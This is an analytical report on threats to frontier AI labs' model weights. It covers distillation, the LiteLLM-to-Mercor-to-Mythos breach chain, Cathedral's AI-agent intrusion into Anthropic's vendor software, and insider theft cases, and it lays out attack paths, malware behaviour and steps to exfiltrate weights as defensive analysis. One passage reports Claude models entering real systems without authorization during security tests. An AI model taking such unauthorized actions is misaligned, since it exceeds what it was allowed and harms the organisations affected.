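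The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At the assumed price of $15 per million tokens, buying 10 billion tokens would add less than 3% to that figure. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek would have saved more by avoiding the research and computing needed to produce equally good data itself.

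A rival that can get most of what it wants through distillation has less to gain from stealing weights, and theft carries far greater risks. If labs get better at blocking distillation, a stolen copy becomes more attractive, partly because its holder could generate as much training data as they liked without a lab limiting the requests or altering the answers.

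## From LiteLLM to Mercor to Claude Mythos: a breach passed along suppliers

Labs also depend on their suppliers' accounts and keys, which they can't easily check or cancel. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a free software library, and Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, lost data as a result. On April 7, a few people in an online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, reportedly with the help of details from Mercor. Mercor blames LiteLLM for its breach, but the claim that Mercor's data helped anyone access Mythos comes from one anonymous source. News reports nevertheless tend to present these events as a single chain in which each breach caused the next.

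### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets developers call hundreds of language models without writing separate code for each provider. Python programmers usually download it from PyPI, a public index of software packages. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reposts an analysis by the security company Snyk, reports roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. Many of these probably come from automated systems that reinstall their software each time they run, so LiteLLM has far fewer users than that.

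The attackers were TeamPCP, the group that offered Mistral's code for sale two months later. They began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws and that LiteLLM ran automatically when preparing new versions. Snyk says that TeamPCP got a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI login by compromising Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the same explanation, but only as what the company believes. The attackers left LiteLLM's public source code alone and uploaded altered packages straight to PyPI, so a developer who read the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

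Integrity360, a security company, gives a timeline for March 24 (all times are UTC):

- At 10:39, TeamPCP published the first bad version, 1.82.7.
- At 10:52, it published 1.82.8, with a more aggressive way of running the malware.
- At 11:48, researchers at a company called FutureSearch discovered the malware, because it had started copy after copy of itself until their computer crashed.

PyPI then quarantined the package at 13:38, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health organisations. The bad versions were therefore live for about three hours, the same figure Snyk gives. LiteLLM says they were live for "about 40 minutes", but then PyPI would have removed them around 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch noticed anything, so three hours seems more likely. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package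 up to 16:00 that they may be affected.

At its usual rate, LiteLLM would have had about 425,000 downloads in three hours, or 94,000 in 40 minutes. Not all of these would have contained malware, because many projects pin their software, so they always install the same tested version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it as a gateway, was not affected because it pins its components.

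The malware searched infected machines for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to remote machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the malware also had tools for spreading through a Kubernetes cluster and a backdoor for installing more software later.

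LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate and paused new releases until March 30. Its users had the harder job of replacing every secret on every affected machine, much as Drift's customers did in 2025.

Some reports also blame Delve, a startup that had provided LiteLLM's security certifications. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* repeats an allegation, attributed to TechCrunch, that attackers breached LiteLLM because of "fake security credentials" from Delve. This doesn't fit LiteLLM's account, which traces the attack to Trivy and doesn't mention Delve. The word "credentials" may have caused some confusion, since a certification describes a company's security practices and can't be used to log in to PyPI.

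A weaker version of the allegation is possible. A strict auditor might have noticed that a scanning tool could expose the login for publishing LiteLLM, and a worthless certificate could have given customers false confidence. But there is no public evidence that either problem affected the attack. Infinity Compliance reports that LiteLLM has since moved its certifications from Delve to a competitor, Vanta. That isn't evidence of Delve's guilt either, because a company that has just suffered a public breach has good reason to drop a controversial certifier.

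### The breach of Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (2026). At the end of March, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had led to a breach of its systems. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. If that is right, nearly all the victims either didn't know they were affected or hadn't disclosed it a week after the attack.

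The extortion group LAPSUS$, or a group using its name, claimed responsibility. The Record reports that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, while the SANS Internet Storm Center puts the claim at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. That much source code is hard to believe, because at 40 bytes per line it would be more than 23 billion lines, which a three-year-old startup could not have written. Unless the group was exaggerating, the 939 gigabytes probably include data and many duplicates.

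LAPSUS$ seems to have some real data. It published samples that included Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI and contractors. Mercor didn't immediately answer The Record's questions about the group's claims.

It is also unclear how LAPSUS$ got the data when TeamPCP had carried out the LiteLLM attack. Security Magazine mentions speculation that the two groups have begun to cooperate. TeamPCP may have sold or given LAPSUS$ a stolen login, or LAPSUS$ may have got in separately. If access was sold on a criminal market anywhere in this chain, it was probably at this step. The public evidence is not enough to support the claim in Tom's Hardware that LAPSUS$ targeted Mercor deliberately. LAPSUS$ later claimed to be offering the roughly four terabytes to buyers, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain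 Attack*.

Mercor's customers responded in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, which left some contractors unable to log hours. OpenAI continued its Mercor projects but began checking whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the breach did not affect its users' data, Benzinga reports. Anthropic also opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

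These companies were worried about their training methods. A lab's instructions to contractors, and the rules they use to grade answers, can show which skills the lab wants its next model to have and how it tries to teach them. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the attackers may have taken such information. None of the three customers has confirmed it. These documents are small enough that they could be part of a four-terabyte theft without anyone knowing for certain.

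The breach also exposed contractors' personal data. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. One of the lawsuits covers more than 40,000 people. Someone with the stolen data might be able to identify contractors who do work for a particular lab, which would help a criminal bribe or impersonate them.

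### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, two weeks after the LiteLLM attack. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. They were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, for example by using bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies have left exposed.

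According to Bloomberg's source, the group needed two things:

- **A way in.** One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used this person's access.
- **An address.** The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format that Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed this format.

Tymoteusz, a forum commenter quoting Bloomberg's article, points out that Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. The commenter also compares the guessed address to an earlier mistake at Anthropic involving the web address of unreleased blog posts that mentioned Mythos.

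The group seems to have done little with the model. The Decoder reports that the group built simple websites and, according to the source, also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware says the group chose harmless tasks to avoid Anthropic's attention. A system that screens for dangerous requests would be unlikely to flag someone building a website, so Anthropic or its contractor would have had to notice who was using the model to catch this group.

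Apparently neither did so for two weeks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its article, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorized access, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the problem from journalists.

A more ambitious group could have used the time to collect training data for distillation. If the model wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping for 14 days, one session would produce about 60 million tokens. Collecting 10 billion in that time would take about 165 simultaneous sessions, which somebody would probably have noticed.

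Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, Particle.news' summary of a report by the news agency AFP, adds that this environment was separate from the systems for paying customers, and that the incident was Anthropic's third internal security issue in a month. Anthropic made these statements within days of learning about the problem, when it may not have known much. It doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation.

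Anthropic still gave more organisations access after the incident, adding 150 in June for a total of about 200, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Testing the links

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy | LiteLLM and Snyk | Well supported, though LiteLLM calls it a belief |
| The LiteLLM attack led to Mercor's breach | Mercor | Confirmed by the company |
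| LAPSUS$ took about four terabytes from Mercor | LAPSUS$ | Alleged, but the samples suggest that it has some data |
| Attackers took labs' training methods from Mercor | Wired, as The Next Web reports | Possible, not confirmed |
| Outsiders used Mythos from April 7 | Bloomberg, from a source, documents and a demonstration | Reported with good evidence; Anthropic confirmed only an investigation |
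| Mercor's data helped them find Mythos | Bloomberg's source | Alleged by one person |
| They also reached other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | Alleged by one person |
| Delve is partly to blame for the LiteLLM breach | Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch | Alleged, and a poor fit with LiteLLM's account |
| Someone took the weights of Mythos | Nobody | No evidence so far |

The link between Mercor and Mythos is plausible. LAPSUS$ had published samples about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Slack messages or tickets could easily contain a model's address. But a live demonstration can show only that the group had access, not where it learned the format of the address. The group constantly searches the internet for such details and could have found it somewhere else.

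Even if the source is right, the leak probably mattered much less than the contractor's access. Tom's Hardware probably overstates the leak's role when it writes that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor". An address should be useless without a working login, and someone with a login could have tried a few likely addresses without the Mercor data. The group's access to other unreleased models, if real, suggests that the contractor's account could use anything in that environment if the user knew its address.

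If so, Anthropic or its contractor was relying on a secret address to restrict a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticizes Anthropic for restricting the model through vendor environments rather than technical controls. Checking each account's permission for each model would have stopped the group even if the entire Mercor database had been public.

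The contractor's employee was a member of the forum and seems to have taken part out of curiosity. Nobody has reported a payment, so this person was an insider but not, as far as is known, a recruited one. A criminal could have paid for the same access, which the employee needed no special skill to provide. The bribes that Coinbase's support agents accepted suggest that it might not have cost much.

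### Contractors and data suppliers as a route to AI companies

Each supplier in these cases held something different that an attacker might want. LiteLLM's code ran on its users' machines, next to their keys. Mercor had customers' data and knew who worked on it. The evaluation contractor had working access to unreleased models so that it could test what they could do before release. This access makes evaluators an unusually attractive target, but labs can't easily stop using them, because with fewer outside tests a lab would be more likely to overlook something dangerous about its own model.

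Labs also share suppliers. After the breach at Mercor, at least three competing AI companies had to find out what they had lost, and each had to rely largely on Mercor and its investigators to tell them. A lab can pause its contract, as Meta did, but this can't recover data that LAPSUS$ already has. Labs may be even less aware of their software suppliers. A lab may run LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other packages, including some for building AI agents, install it automatically.

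The risk also grows with the number of outside organisations that have access. Suppose each organisation with access to a restricted model has a 1% chance per year of letting an unauthorized person use it, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, roughly the number that had Mythos before June, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. The real rate could be much higher or lower, but a lab that shares a model this widely should expect some unauthorized use.

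By contrast, another 150 organisations that only send requests to a model increase the risk to its weights only if their accounts or networks offer a path into the systems where the lab keeps the model. Such paths can exist. Later in 2026, the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

### What would have had to fail next

The forum group got the use of a restricted model, not possession of it. To get from there to a copy of the weights, it would have needed at least three more failures:

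1. **Separation.** The group would have had to get out of the contractor's environment and into the systems where Anthropic stores or runs Mythos. Anthropic has found no sign of this.
2. **Permission.** It would then have needed an account that could read the weight files, or control of a machine with the weights in memory. A contractor who tests a model by sending it prompts needs neither.
3. **Transfer.** It would have had to copy the files out before anyone stopped it.

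If LAPSUS$ is telling the truth, Mercor failed to stop the theft of four terabytes of data, enough to hold two copies of a trillion-weight model. Mercor is not a frontier lab, and it may routinely move a lot of video, which could hide a large transfer. Still, the theft would suggest that a lab should not rely on file size alone to protect a copy of its weights held by a supplier.

A copy of the weights held by a supplier would make theft much easier, because an intruder there would not need to enter the lab's systems. An evaluator might need more than prompts for some tests, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive or studying its internal activations as it runs. A lab can allow both on its own machines, but it could also hand over the weights, which RAND calls on-premises deployment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic gave them to this contractor.

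The LiteLLM malware could have provided a shorter route than the one through Mercor and the forum, because it collected cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens from the machines that installed it. If an engineer at a frontier lab had installed a bad version on a machine with a credential for the weight storage, TeamPCP would have had that credential within minutes, without needing a contractor or a guessed address. It would still have had to recognise the credential among the secrets of possibly thousands of companies, use it before the lab replaced it, and get the files out. Nothing public suggests that a lab lost such a credential in March.

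## Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

The people who used Claude Mythos without permission apparently never left a contractor's environment. Six months later, in October 2026, a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's own business systems while testing the company's security. The case gives some evidence of how separate a lab's weights are from its office software, and of how cheaply an outsider can now get into that software.

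### The test

Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's disbanded cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. According to Constantin (2026) in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*, the company builds AI-driven cyber attack and defense tools for the US military.

Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which lets outside researchers look for flaws in the company's systems and rewards them for reporting any. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to other companies' software that Anthropic uses for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says its agents found ways to reach sensitive information there in less than 12 hours.

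That figure leaves out the failed days, so an attacker who started from nothing might have needed most of a week. Public sources don't show how many agents Cathedral ran, what they cost, or how much its staff guided them. Cathedral sells AI-driven tools, so it has some reason to play down its staff's role.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the things the agents could reach, based on The Washington Post's account of Cathedral's draft report. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and mentioned business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account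 records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. The word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. It is also unclear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. The response was much less impressive if the alert came days before anyone acted on it.

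凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news article that also relies on the Post, describes the response in more detail. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. It has found no sign that anyone other than Cathedral used the flaws. Cathedral says it told Anthropic and the suppliers earlier in October, before the story became public on the 26th, and it is withholding the suppliers' names for security reasons.

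### The dispute

In its draft report, Cathedral wrote that the weaknesses it found should be "a wake-up call for every company in America". It also described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defenses protecting the country's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security.

The two companies also disagree about the bounty programme's rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice. This doesn't really answer the accusation, because a researcher can access very little data and still not disclose everything they did. Anthropic's logs might settle the matter, but outsiders can't check them.

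An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration took Cathedral's findings very seriously, telling the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. According to 凤凰网, the official also compared what Anthropic controls to nearly weapons-grade nuclear material. That comparison could fit the weights of a dangerous model, but Cathedral reached sales and personnel records.

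All of these parties have a stake in how the intrusion is perceived. Cathedral sells security tools, and breaking into a famous AI company is good advertising for them. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, and the administration was working with it on exercises about AI conflicts, so the alarmed official works for a government that is also a Cathedral customer. One of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a reason to make the intrusion sound small. Associated Press' *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026), also published on October 26, reports that the company had filed to sell its shares to the public.

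The Post asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the draft report. Stamos concluded that the researchers had found significant problems. Stamos thinks outside suppliers' applications that connect to a company's systems are a risk everywhere and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better. Cognition competes with Anthropic in coding tools, so this assessment calls for some caution, but it fits the known facts better than Anthropic's or Cathedral's. Anthropic managed its suppliers' software badly enough to expose sensitive records about its staff, but Cathedral has shown nothing that would amount to a theft of the technology itself.

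When an Anthropic employee resigned publicly in September, they criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software while it developed dangerous AI, and wrote that such technology should not be launched from a private company's Slack. The intrusion a few weeks later supports the worry about ordinary software, though it doesn't show that Anthropic relies on such software to protect its weights.

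### The barrier between office software and weights

By all accounts, the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its weights held. Anthropic is the only direct source for this, but Cathedral's own list of what it reached contains neither weights nor source code. If the startup exaggerates, as Anthropic claims, it is very unlikely to have left those out. If Anthropic describes them correctly, the days of failed attempts on its own software also suggest that the company protects the software it builds better than the software it buys.

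However, the entry was not a very demanding test of the separation. If Cathedral kept its access to a minimum, as it says, its agents may never have tried to get from the business systems to the weights. A thief would have tried, and could have started by searching Slack, where years of a lab's messages could contain passwords and cloud keys like those the Drift attacker looked for in support records.

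The risk to the weights also depends on which kind of "IT systems" Cathedral entered, and Anthropic has not made that public. A system that manages staff accounts might let an intruder take over the login of someone who can read the weights, but one for ordering laptops is of little use to a thief.

Anthropic cut off the access within a day, at least on the more favourable reading of its statement, whereas a crime syndicate has several months under RAND's definition. The intrusion is therefore decent evidence that a skilled team can't get from a lab's sales software to its weights in a few hours, but much weaker evidence about what an intruder could do if unnoticed for weeks.

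OpenAI had a comparable experience in September, when ethical hackers, with help from Anthropic's Claude, found flaws that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Those accounts could contain confidential questions and documents, but access to them falls far short of access to model weights.

### Pay and staff records as an aid to recruiters

Records like those Cathedral reached could help someone decide which employees to bribe or deceive. This is an inference from the kinds of data involved. Nobody has reported that a criminal or a state obtained these records or used them to approach anyone at Anthropic.

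A recruiter who wants a lab's weights has to find one of the few people with useful access. Job titles on public profiles rarely show who can approve a large transfer or who looks after the storage, but meeting transcripts might. Medusa's recruiter wrongly assumed that Joe Tidy had high-level access at the BBC, and a few internal transcripts would probably have prevented the mistake.

A recruiter could use pay records to find staff who earn much less than colleagues in the same job. The records are less useful for finding people who badly need money, because they would not show debts like those that allegedly drew Ryan Goldberg into the BlackCat attacks. Anthropic's staff are also likely to be well paid, so a recruiter might mostly use the records to estimate how large a bribe would have to be.

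Even modestly better targeting could greatly increase an outsider's chance of recruiting an employee. If 1% of employees would accept an offer and 10% would report it, the outsider has about a 9% chance of success. If internal records let the outsider pick people of whom 5% would accept, the chance rises to 33%. Both acceptance rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a list of names and salaries can matter to the security of weights even though it contains no passwords.

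Deception may be the more common use because it doesn't require a dishonest employee. Someone who knows what a team discussed last week and who its outside partners are can pose more convincingly as a colleague or supplier. The knowledge also lasts. Anthropic could close Cathedral's access in a day, but if a hostile intruder had copied the records, they would have stayed useful until many of the people in them had changed jobs.

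### What cheap intrusion does to the market for access

Cathedral had $160 million from investors and chose a single famous target. Other attackers have used agents on many targets at once. Yildirim describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents powered by DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code against more than 1,200 business websites and broke into over 100 of them within several weeks. If that took five weeks, the hacker broke into about 20 sites a week, the same rate at which brokers posted offers across the five forums Rapid7 studied in late 2025. This comparison overstates the hacker's success, because many companies keep their website separate from their internal network, and access to the website alone would sell for less.

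Agents also collect credentials. Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter, reported in March that an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw had exploited automated build systems in code repositories belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security, and stolen tokens. It also took over the repository of Trivy, the scanning tool that TeamPCP used to reach LiteLLM later that month. TeamPCP may have benefited from what the bot took, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

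Some of these intrusions involved no criminals. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems without authorization during security tests.

The Chinese-speaking hacker needed about 12 attempts for each success. At that rate, and ignoring the hacker's own time, using agents to gain access is cheaper than buying it from a broker at the average asking price of $439 if each attempt costs less than about $37. Attackers who run their agents on stolen API keys pay almost nothing.

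A similar estimate is possible for a chosen target. Suppose Cathedral ran 100 agents at $10 an hour each (both figures are guesses). Twelve hours would cost $12,000 and four days of failed attempts beforehand another $96,000, for a total of $108,000. That is within the range of $12,000 to $145,000 that brokers' usual rates imply for a large lab, so an attacker who wants a particular lab might not need to wait for a broker to get access to it. The attacker would still need Cathedral's skill, which is harder to price.

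Cheaper production should push prices down. Darkweb IQ already attributes part of the recent fall in asking prices to AI tools, but no published data separate their effect from that of other causes. Agents could also raise the price of ordinary staff logins if they can do the tedious work that buyers of these logins now have to do themselves. Brokers who charge extra for administrator rights may then lose some of their advantage.

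A broker has to maintain access until a buyer pays, which can take days or weeks. Access that a victim closes within a day, as Anthropic says it did, is therefore almost worthless to brokers. They might respond by breaking into a company only after a customer has ordered access to it, and such deals would leave even fewer traces on public forums.

Most organisations are slower than that. Two US senators warned in a letter that testing and installing fixes can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A federal directive from June gives civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test*. The directive does not bind private companies, and three days is still six times as long as Cathedral's agents needed. Anthropic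 avoided the problem by switching the software off. A company can do without a sales tool for a few days, but perhaps not without the system that runs its logins.

Companies are meanwhile connecting more software, including AI assistants, to their systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced. The researchers did not break into Anthropic itself. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately still had none in late November.

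Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that familiar security measures can largely control the threat from AI agents. Cathedral's test partly supports them, since the agents failed against software Anthropic had built but succeeded where Anthropic depended on suppliers. But agents that are cheap to run make neglected software more dangerous because they can try all of it, including tools a human attacker would find too dull to examine.

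Agents that can also get through well-guarded systems would be the greater danger to the weights. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that a US official told the Associated Press in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test with intelligence agencies. One account quoted by The Next Web (2026) said this took hours instead of weeks. The Next Web cautions that such a test demonstrates speed and is not evidence of an actual breach. The testers may also have started with access that a criminal would lack. But if criminals get models this capable, a lab will have less reason to assume that an intruder who gets into its sales software can't get any further.

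## Employees accused of taking secrets from OpenAI, Google and xAI

Employees already have some of the access that outsiders would have to buy, steal or gain by breaking in. Prosecutors or employers have accused three engineers at OpenAI, Google and xAI of misusing such access to take company secrets. Only the case against Linwei Ding of Google has led to a verdict, and a judge later threw out half of that verdict. Nobody has publicly accused any of the three men of taking a model's weights.

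### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff who search for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department press release, dates the installation to about September 28.

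The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on October 9. His online profiles describe him as an engineering lead who worked on OpenAI's platform for agents (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Prosecutors have charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, according to CNBC, as cited in RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026).

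ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded the employee near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to enter it. Prosecutors also allege that he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and that he used his spouse's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder and encrypting the audio. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him coming in on October 5 and looking behind the television.

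Forlini treats this visit as another security failure. The lapse may have been partly deliberate, since OpenAI had already removed the recorder and was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The visit also gave prosecutors some of their best evidence.

OpenAI calls the recorder sophisticated and says it was designed to send data in a way that avoided monitoring. The device in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, so a capable engineer could probably have built it alone.

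The criminal complaint doesn't explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. No public evidence links him to a rival company, a criminal buyer or a government. Several news reports mention his nationality, but that is not evidence of such a link. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. As of mid-October, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked.

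### Linwei Ding's copies of Google's files

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. They could have helped someone build a similar data centre, but they did not contain a model.

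The suspected beneficiaries were two Chinese technology companies. Ding had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one, a start-up, and had founded the other. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took about 19 months to discover the copying. According to the 2024 indictment, it noticed a separate upload in early December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had kept none of Google's information. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads. He had already downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning.

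In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient and acquitted him of all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade secret convictions stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison.

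Some later accounts leave out the acquittal. In October, when the United States sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to an investment firm, China Money Network still described him as convicted of espionage. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding's defense against the espionage counts, but it is also embarrassing for Google, which failed to notice the theft for more than a year and a half.

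### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped train its Grok models and had access to parts of all its technology. xAI alleges that on July 25, 2025, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That was the day he received the second of two payments for xAI shares, which came to about $7 million in total.

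Li resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On his last day, August 1, he signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers.

xAI also alleges that Li deleted logs and renamed files to hide what he had done, and that he admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accuses him of taking its "entire code base". xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but it does not list them among the things it says Li took.

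Federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information. Her order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025) is not a verdict. Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation.

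xAI named OpenAI as the beneficiary in a separate lawsuit, and Lin dismissed that suit twice. In February 2026 she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of those employees, as Heise's *No plausible claim* notes. In June she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Neither ruling decided whether Li took anything.

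### No sign of a criminal recruiter

| Case | How the company found out | Time to discovery | Possible beneficiary | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | A search for surveillance devices | About 2 days | None publicly identified | Criminal charge, not-guilty plea |
| Ding, Google | News of his own company, then a search of old logs | About 19 months | His company and a start-up that courted him | Guilty of trade secret theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing |
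| Li, xAI | A routine log review | 17 days | A future employer, according to xAI; the court found no sign that OpenAI induced a theft | Civil allegations, temporary order in 2025 |

Nothing in the public record connects any of the three to the brokers, escrow services and forum advertisements that criminals use to recruit employees. Ding's own ambitions are enough to explain his theft, and xAI ties Li's alleged copying to an ordinary job offer. Engineers can evidently take secrets and find a use for them without a criminal market.

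The absence of a criminal recruiter in these cases is only weak evidence about how common such recruiters are. The motive in the OpenAI case is unknown, so it adds almost nothing, leaving two cases. If criminal recruiters were behind a third of all thefts by AI engineers, there would still be a 44% chance that neither of two randomly chosen cases involved one.

Public cases may underrepresent recruited insiders, because a professional recruiter would try to keep them from making obvious mistakes, such as pitching a rival company to investors while still employed.

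### Bribery, extortion and false friends

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how outsiders might obtain a lab's research ideas. The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people. They were rating threats to ideas, so the ranking may not hold for model weights.

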